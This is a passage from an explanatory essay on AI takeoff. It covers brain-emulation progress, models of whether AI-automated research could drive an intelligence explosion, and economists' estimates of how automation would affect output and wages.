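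Zanichelli and colleagues think a shortage of data is a more fundamental obstacle to brain emulation than computing power. They estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 calculations per second, which one top AI chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such chips. But nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections, and nobody knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. The researchers also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

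Whether data or computing is the main obstacle affects how suddenly emulations would arrive. If it is data, computing is less likely to arrive last than Sandberg's model suggests, and a hardware overhang is more likely. The enormous demand for AI chips is another reason to expect an overhang. But if an emulation needs far more detail than these simple models contain, computing could still hold it back.

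### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body. Accounts of the brain's size range from 125,000 to 140,000 neurons, with about 50 million connections. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the system works. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with food into currents in the matching sensory neurons and lets the activity spread. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry the brain's commands. Some steer, one sets forward speed and one extends the mouthparts to feed. A separate model supplies the visual signals, and the body is an existing mechanical model of a fly with 87 joints.

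Eon's public evidence was a video in which the fly moved about, rubbed its front feet together and drank. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the company released code for the brain, which came from a 2024 *Nature* paper, but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. The earlier work did include a proper test. As Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* recounts, its researchers activated the model's sugar- or water-sensing neurons and accurately predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. That is good evidence about a feeding circuit, but it doesn't show that the virtual fly behaves like a real one in general. (The paper's lead author, Philip Shiu, is now a senior scientist at Eon and also co-wrote the 2025 report.)

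The model is very crude. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that every neuron in it has the same settings. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. The wiring map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or what electrical properties a neuron has. The model can succeed anyway because flies have very similar brains and their wiring largely determines what they do. Mineault notes that learning matters much more in the cortex of mammals. This is a serious problem for getting from flies to ems, because employers would be paying for what a particular person had learned.

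On 3 September 2026, a larger team published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still connected to the brain. Checking it by hand took 44 person-years. Within two days, a graduate student, Evan Smith, had used the language model GPT-6 Astra to put it into the video game Minecraft. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), concluded that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of individual hobbyists.

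Mineault disagrees and writes that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admits that it is overtrained on a single track and barely uses what the fly sees. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so ordinary machine learning produces much of the behavior.

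Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, but no complete mouse connectome exists, and current mapping projects aim to cover 2–3% of the brain. Trained AI is also helping emulation research. It traces neurons in microscope images with far fewer errors than older methods, and it helped to build Smith's simulation. If human emulation succeeds, other AI may well have done most of the research.

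### Hanson's view since ChatGPT

Hanson's public position has changed less than AI technology has. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. After ChatGPT, he complained in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) that large language models had "spooked" people into calling for AI research to be slowed or stopped. His forecast quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* still allows centuries for the next growth transition. He names AI as the most likely cause, perhaps as emulations and perhaps in some more alien form, so he now puts less weight on emulations coming first.

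The episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* describe an interview where Hanson compares ems with language models. The topics include reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. That timeline is much shorter than his survey implied, though he seems to be discussing a possibility rather than making a firm prediction. He also argues that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to what AI will do in the economy, and that automation has grown steadily while computing power has grown exponentially. This argument is his best defence, because his forecasts were always about work rather than tests, and a model can get hundreds of times better on METR's measure while employers change fairly little.

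Hanson has lately written more about how people regard AI. In an April 2023 essay, excerpted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023), he blames the tendency to "other" AIs partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on fear of change. By autumn 2026 most of the posts on his blog were about cultural change, but he returned to this theme on 25 September with "Don't Other AIs".

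### Which parts of the em economy fit trained AI?

Hanson's reasoning about copying ems applies almost unchanged to trained AI. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, without needing anyone to volunteer for a brain scan. Hanson's 2001 model of wages applies too, and trained AI might push wages lower than ems would, because it needs no time off and its developer can build a smaller version for simple jobs.

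The transition to trained AI would probably be more gradual than a transition to ems. An em that functions at all can do nearly everything the scanned person could, so Hanson expects ems to displace most workers within a short period. He expects other software to take over more slowly because it is better at some tasks than others. Trained AI has been uneven in this way so far, so it fits his model of machines taking over one kind of job at a time better than it fits the sudden switch in the book.

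More hardware can also make trained AI faster, up to a point. But Hanson expects typical ems to run fast so that they can finish their careers before their skills become obsolete. That reason doesn't apply to trained AI, because when its skills go out of date, the developer can train a replacement and switch every copy over. Without that reason for such high speeds, the case for packing everyone into a few dense cities is also weaker.

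Hanson's predictions about motives and social life are the least likely to hold for other kinds of AI, because he based them on the kinds of people employers would choose to scan. A language model learns from what people have written, and may sound conscientious without having the motives that make a person so. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the wings and muscles of birds. Some researchers hope that emulations would be easier to align with human values because their architecture mirrors ours. Hanson is right that strangeness alone doesn't make a mind hostile, but his hope that ems would respect human property depends on their being much like us. He would need a separate argument for systems that aren't.

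Developers can also redesign trained AI whenever they like, not just make small tweaks to it. An economy of trained AI might therefore never become stable enough to describe in as much detail as Hanson describes the em era.

### If other AI comes first

Hanson thinks ems would still matter if they arrived second. Old technologies often survive beside new ones. People still walk despite having cars, and only about half of people live in cities, ten thousand years after the first cities appeared. Human brains are now at a disadvantage because their hardware barely improves, but ems would run on the same computers as other software. Mental work is also extremely varied, so Hanson expects ems to win back many jobs from other software. He thinks his book would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income.

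For these reasons, he raised to 80% his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide. But the claim concerns a period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, so it is little help in predicting whether or when that will happen.

Hanson's argument also relies on a view of software that now looks dated. He contrasted the brain, which integrates its abilities closely, with programs that people assemble from separate modules, and he thought it "crazy" to expect one team to invent a general system that suddenly outperformed everything else. No team has done that, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer legal questions, and these abilities come from training one network rather than joining separate tools. The brain's advantage in integration may therefore be much smaller than he supposed.

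A better reason to study ems is that we know more about them than about any other hypothetical worker of human ability, because we know what people can do. One reader of Hanson's blog doubts that his exact scenario will happen but returns to its economics whenever he tries to imagine abundant language models. Hanson's own case for ems arriving second also depends on the first ems being cheaper than trained AI systems, or better at something that somebody still wanted to buy, because wages might by then have fallen to the cost of running those systems.

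## Can AI research speed itself up enough to drive a takeoff?

Hanson estimated that human-level AI other than brain emulations was centuries away, assuming that AI research would keep roughly the pace of other innovation. That assumption fails if AI systems do enough of the research themselves. Companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and find cheaper ways to train the next model, so a feedback loop exists. It is much harder to tell whether the loop could keep speeding up AI progress without more researchers and more computer chips every year.

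In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But an explosion isn't guaranteed if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR express the condition for an explosion in terms of a few elasticities.

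### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given standard. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. Capability is what the trained system can do. Better algorithms raise capability because the same chips can then train a better system. A more capable system, in turn, helps researchers find better algorithms.

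Algorithms also affect their own progress directly. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. The condition for capability to keep accelerating on fixed outside inputs is

direct elasticity + (elasticity of discovery to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithms) > 1

"Discovery" here means the amount by which algorithms improve each year. The threshold is 1 because if algorithms become twice as efficient and the yearly improvement also doubles, the percentage growth rate stays the same. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct elasticity is well below 1, so the loop through capability has to add enough to bring the total up to 1.

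Two invented cases show how sensitive the outcome is. In both, the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1% gain in capability raises discovery by 0.8%, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year. The only difference is that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5% in one case and 0.9% in the other.

| | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
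| Time for ten doublings | about 20 years | about 7 years |
| Eleventh doubling | 4 years | about 5 months |

Shulman's 2008 equation for emulated engineers divides into fading and accelerating cases in much the same way. Full automation isn't part of the condition, so a company could automate all its research and still see progress fade, or see it accelerate while people still did part of the work.

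### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Nobody can measure most of these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. AI companies' staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

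Another factor is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

There is almost no evidence about the last factor, how much a gain in capability adds to research effort, so they calculate how large it would need to be. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. The 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must therefore supply at least another doubling of effort, or about 15% per point (continuously compounded; nearer 17% as an ordinary percentage). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make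 Anthropic's research more productive by that much.

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported the fourfold boost mentioned earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Averaging 15% would require a nearly twelvefold gain.

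The 9% average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimate the boost, and a fourfold boost to engineers' work would speed up research by less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. The survey also appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used to count the 16 points. But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the entire fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 17% on the paper's scale, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

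The 15% is no firmer. Published estimates of the growth of algorithmic efficiency vary widely, and putting some of the others into the same formula moves the threshold to either side of 9%:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The threshold also depends on how fast research effort has been growing. The calculation leaves out the growing use of AI systems as researchers because data is lacking. If companies spent a tenth of their research budgets on running such systems, and the use of these systems had grown 100-fold in six months, total research effort would be growing nearly twice as fast as the paper assumes. The threshold would then be about 27%, unless algorithms had also been improving faster.

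The paper also provides enough information for a second estimate, which doesn't rely on staff's own sense of their productivity. Research from 2023 implies that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to running 15–30% more copies of the same AI. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is still low. The 2023 research is out of date, but this estimate supports their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

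### What AI companies report

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the AI companies' own figures. Its 22 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

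Anthropic calculated the 26% by sorting its work into 378 categories, rating how far AI had automated each one, and weighting each by the staff time spent on it. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, wanted to know which tasks remained to be automated. But he explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that Anthropic publishes only totals, so outsiders can't use the list of tasks or check the ratings.

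If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, far short of four times. A larger gain would require AI to speed up the work that people still lead, or to do useful research that nobody previously had time for.

Other measures have the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily better code. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. A more interesting result is that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview showed better judgement than human researchers about what to do next in AI research 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

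OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is better evidence than a survey because chips are scarce and the company could have used them for something else. But outsiders don't know the starting share, and if it was 0.01%, it rose to only 1%. OpenAI also says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

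These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work. They are only indirect evidence about the speed of progress, which depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the companies.

### People, computing power and data

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay so, because the elasticities can fall when an input such as human labour runs short. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one stage a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency nearly doubles, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less where checking takes many, as when it redesigns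 a model's architecture.

Experiments also need computing power. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. A better algorithm would reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but the largest training runs would become more ambitious to the same degree, and experiments would have to grow with them. Researchers could avoid this constraint by learning more from small experiments. They already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small tests may miss what matters at the largest scale.

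Fixed computing power for training could be an even more basic limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If companies stopped adding chips, AI researchers might invent many better algorithms that were of little use on the chips they had. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the problem may be smaller than this history suggests, because companies whose computing power grew every year had little reason to look for algorithms that did well without more of it.

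Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer in seconds, but in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

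AI could therefore become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow capabilities from broad ones, and the feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A rapid takeoff in coding and mathematics could leave most economic output unaffected for some time, although a very capable narrow system might eventually discover methods that work more broadly.

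### Efficiency versus capability

Most models of the loop treat research effort as a single quantity, so they imply that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students could have done the same.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of those tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each chip on them. An explosion driven by software requires both to improve quickly. Otherwise, either the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, or a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks without a matching gain in efficiency.

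Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, automating half of the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, and automating 90% about 370-fold, even with unlimited computing power. But if extra work on one task could not make up at all for too little work on another, the limits would be twofold and tenfold. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth in AI research.

Tadepalli tests whether recent progress is fast enough by comparing the growth of efficiency and capability with the growth of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubles 1.07 times for every doubling of staff, just above the threshold of 1.

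The estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He bases the 60% on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for testing AI systems. Real research may contain a larger share of very long projects, in which case capability would be growing more slowly than he estimates.

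Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because his inputs are noisy and his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The model also treats superhuman research judgement as just a more efficient way to do tasks that people already do. A more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. It is also the worst measured, with estimates ranging from 9% a year to more than threefold. No simulation produces an explosion when efficiency growth is in the lowest fifth of its range, but 85% do when it is in the highest fifth.

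This result may look more optimistic about acceleration than the comparison of 9% with 15% because the two calculations answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains from today's AI are already enough to sustain the loop, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent rates of improvement continued.

### What if AI did all the research?

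In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks. Chan and colleagues also consider full automation, which would suddenly make the research workforce enormous. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as current systems do.

In their model, doubling efficiency would then double the workforce, so only the return to research would matter. Progress accelerates if the return is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at exactly 1, while Forethought argued in 2025 that AI software was probably improving fast enough to exceed the threshold. Chan and colleagues use later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1.

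They calculate that, at the average of those estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The calculation ignores shortages of data and computing power. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6, although economists usually expect less than a doubling because people duplicate one another's work. Halving the two elasticities behind the return would leave the return unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Even if they are right that progress would accelerate, the timetable is much less certain.

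Forecasters have been more cautious about the near term. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which rises with more chips and better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

### How long does each round take?

AI systems improve in rounds, whereas the models above treat progress as continuous. Each round involves designing a model, training it and deploying it, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the length of these rounds, which he calls the generation time, determines whether capability could become infinite in finite time.

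Even without rounds, capability can grow faster than any exponential and never become infinite. Suppose capability *A* grows at the rate *A* × log *A*, as it could if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the total rose. The percentage growth rate then keeps increasing, but *A* is finite at every date. The usual economic models instead set the rate to *A* raised to some power. Any power above 1, even 1.001, makes *A* infinite at a definite time, so these models may make infinite growth look easier to reach than it is.

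Infinite capability is even harder to reach if AI improves in separate rounds. Suppose each round takes three months and squares capability, which starts at 2. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in the first year, and reaches a 78-digit number by the end of the second. But it never becomes infinite, because there are only four rounds a year and each adds a finite amount.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and, as in Kremer's model, infinitely many fit into a finite time, here four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so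 on, their total length would grow without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but they affect only a small part of the system. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened generation times, then settle into much faster exponential growth, then level off as it approached some limit.

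The loop could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord's result implies that an elasticity above 1 this year is weak evidence of an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the elasticity and the generation time change later. The measure of capability can also mislead, since METR's task length could in theory become infinite once AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR tests, even if it still couldn't learn or invent as well as people.

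### Loops that run through other industries

Software research may not have to sustain the loop alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one area of research makes others more productive. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the yearly improvement in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Neither field could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. Economic output adds another feedback loop in the model, because a richer economy can pay for more research.

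In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with just 5% of tasks in other sectors, makes growth infinite within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. However, Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Ord's objection also applies to the six-year figure, because growth can't become infinite unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Shortening them is especially difficult for hardware. An AI system can use a better algorithm almost as soon as it finds one, but it may take years to build the factory needed to make a better chip.

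## How would a takeoff show up in output, wages and factories?

An AI system raises output only when somebody uses it to produce something, and almost everything people buy takes many different tasks to produce. A house needs drawings, permits, timber, plumbing and heavy lifting. If AI makes the drawings free, the house gets slightly cheaper and plumbing becomes a larger share of its cost. Economists disagree about AI and growth largely because they disagree about how much of the economy is like this, with the remaining tasks limiting the gains from automating one.

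### Why hard tasks absorb more of the spending

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, the economy combines many tasks to produce output. People do each task until it is automated, and then machines do it. Automating a task raises output because machines are plentiful compared with workers, who can then concentrate on the remaining tasks.

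The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how strongly buyers switch towards a task when it gets cheaper than the others. If the elasticity is 1, they buy just enough more of the cheaper task to keep its share of spending the same. If it is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues assume, the share falls. Farming and manufacturing, for example, have become far more productive, and in many countries they account for a shrinking share of output. Spending shifts towards the sectors that are slow to improve, so they increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

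With an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is simple:

growth factor of output = 1 / (*w*₁/*x*₁ + *w*₂/*x*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the initial shares of spending on easy and hard tasks, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the factors by which the amount of each increases. Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 90% of spending, and nothing changes in the other 10%.

| Increase in the easy tasks | Increase in total output | Share of spending on the hard tasks |
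|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 18% |
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 53% |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10-fold | 100% |

So even if 90% of the economy becomes free, output rises at most tenfold. But growth could be very fast before output reaches that limit. A tenfold rise over a decade is growth of 26% a year, compared with 2.3% a year over a century.

The ceiling also depends on nothing changing in the hard tasks. If people did all the work at the start, and everyone who lost a job to AI could move into the remaining tenth, those tasks would have ten times as many workers and output could rise a hundredfold. But an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the increase would probably fall somewhere between the ceiling and a hundredfold.

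Workers may keep most of the income even when machines do nearly all the tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Growth is steady, and people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. Labour still earns about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. This result requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. If machines also get better at tasks they already do, growth or capital's share of income tends to rise.

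Output grows explosively only in more extreme cases. If machines do every task, extra machines produce enough to build still more, and growth speeds up as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, output in the model can become infinite in finite time, as long as past discoveries make new ones easier to find. Aghion and colleagues doubt that the real economy would follow. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Firms could also lose the incentive to pay for the human part of their research, because they would earn nothing from it if a rival could replace every invention immediately.

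### Weak links, past and future

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the hard tasks weak links and try to measure how much they matter. Their main estimates use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter than in the table above. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI could do all the tasks that software now does, with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.3, or by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5.

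They also consider unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Output then rises by only 19%, but this figure is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 output rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

They estimate that 87% of the growth in American businesses' productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if nobody had automated any new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines.

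No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation had been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across American business, the effect is hard to notice. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks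 always need people. But that simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, and no such jump actually happened.

The slow case is also less settled than it looks. In the version where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

population growth × *F* / (1 − *F*)

where *F* measures the strength of the feedback between output, research and automation. Jones and Tonetti put *F* at 0.95, so with the population growing at 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19%. A shortcut they offer for estimating *F* from the same data gives about 0.98, which implies more than 40%. Above 1, growth explodes. The slow start is a much firmer result than the destination, since the economy would take well over a century to get close.

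The projections also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case. He accepts much of the reasoning but expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

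Weak links don't limit the harm AI can do in the way they limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when every link is essential, breaking one can do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP but still help someone hack the financial system.

### When would wages fall?

Pay depends partly on whether people can change jobs. Suppose again that cognitive work is unlimited, with an elasticity of 0.3, equal numbers of office and physical workers on equal pay, and a fixed stock of buildings and machines. If office workers can't do physical jobs, output rises by 19% and physical workers' pay rises by about 78%, because their work is now scarce. If every office worker can do those jobs equally well, output rises by 48%, but pay for physical work falls by about 63%, because twice as many people are competing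 for it.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when this kind of fall would happen across the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, the computing needed for the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially over time. Once AI can do a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one worker.

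Workers earn more than machines as long as they are scarce where they are needed. As automation spreads, the same capital has to cover more tasks, while the same workers crowd into fewer. Workers stop being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers. With one unit of capital per worker, the threshold is 50%. With ten, it is 91%. Beyond it, some people have to compete with machines at tasks machines can do, and a worker earns only what a machine would. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect where this happens.

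Wages start falling before the threshold. In one example, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. So decades of rising wages wouldn't be good evidence that automation helps workers in the long run.

Investment pushes the other way, because more capital makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate it in four scenarios with an elasticity of 0.5:

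| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Grows quickly at first | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

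The model's starting values imply that pay in the two AGI scenarios ends up about 64% below where it began. Pay stops falling there because the model holds constant what a unit of capital can produce and what it costs. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages keep falling as machine workers get cheaper.

The bout of automation is perhaps the most interesting scenario for policy, because workers would need support for years rather than forever. But the recovery depends on there always being tasks that only people can do, and on investment not running into a shortage of inputs in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after 25 years.

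They also consider more hopeful changes. If AI also speeds up technological progress, it can raise pay along with everything else. Society could reserve certain jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these would keep labour scarce. Slowing automation could also benefit workers substantially, but society would forgo a growing fraction of output. In any of these cases, average pay would hide large differences between workers. If some people's skills are harder to automate than others', a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while most workers' pay collapsed.

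### How investment in chips becomes growth

Korinek and Suh assume a pace of automation, while Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* tries to derive one from spending on chips and research. Investors pay for more chips, better chips and better algorithms. Davidson combines these into effective compute, the computing power that would have been needed to get the same result with older algorithms. The effective compute used in the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI then does some of the work in the economy and in research on chips and software, and its success attracts more investment.

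Davidson's central guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ calculations, and training it to do 20% of those tasks would take a ten-thousandth as many. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, getting from the lower requirement to the higher one takes four years. If it grows twentyfold a year, it takes just over three, close to Davidson's headline figure. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap between the two requirements, for which there is very little direct evidence.

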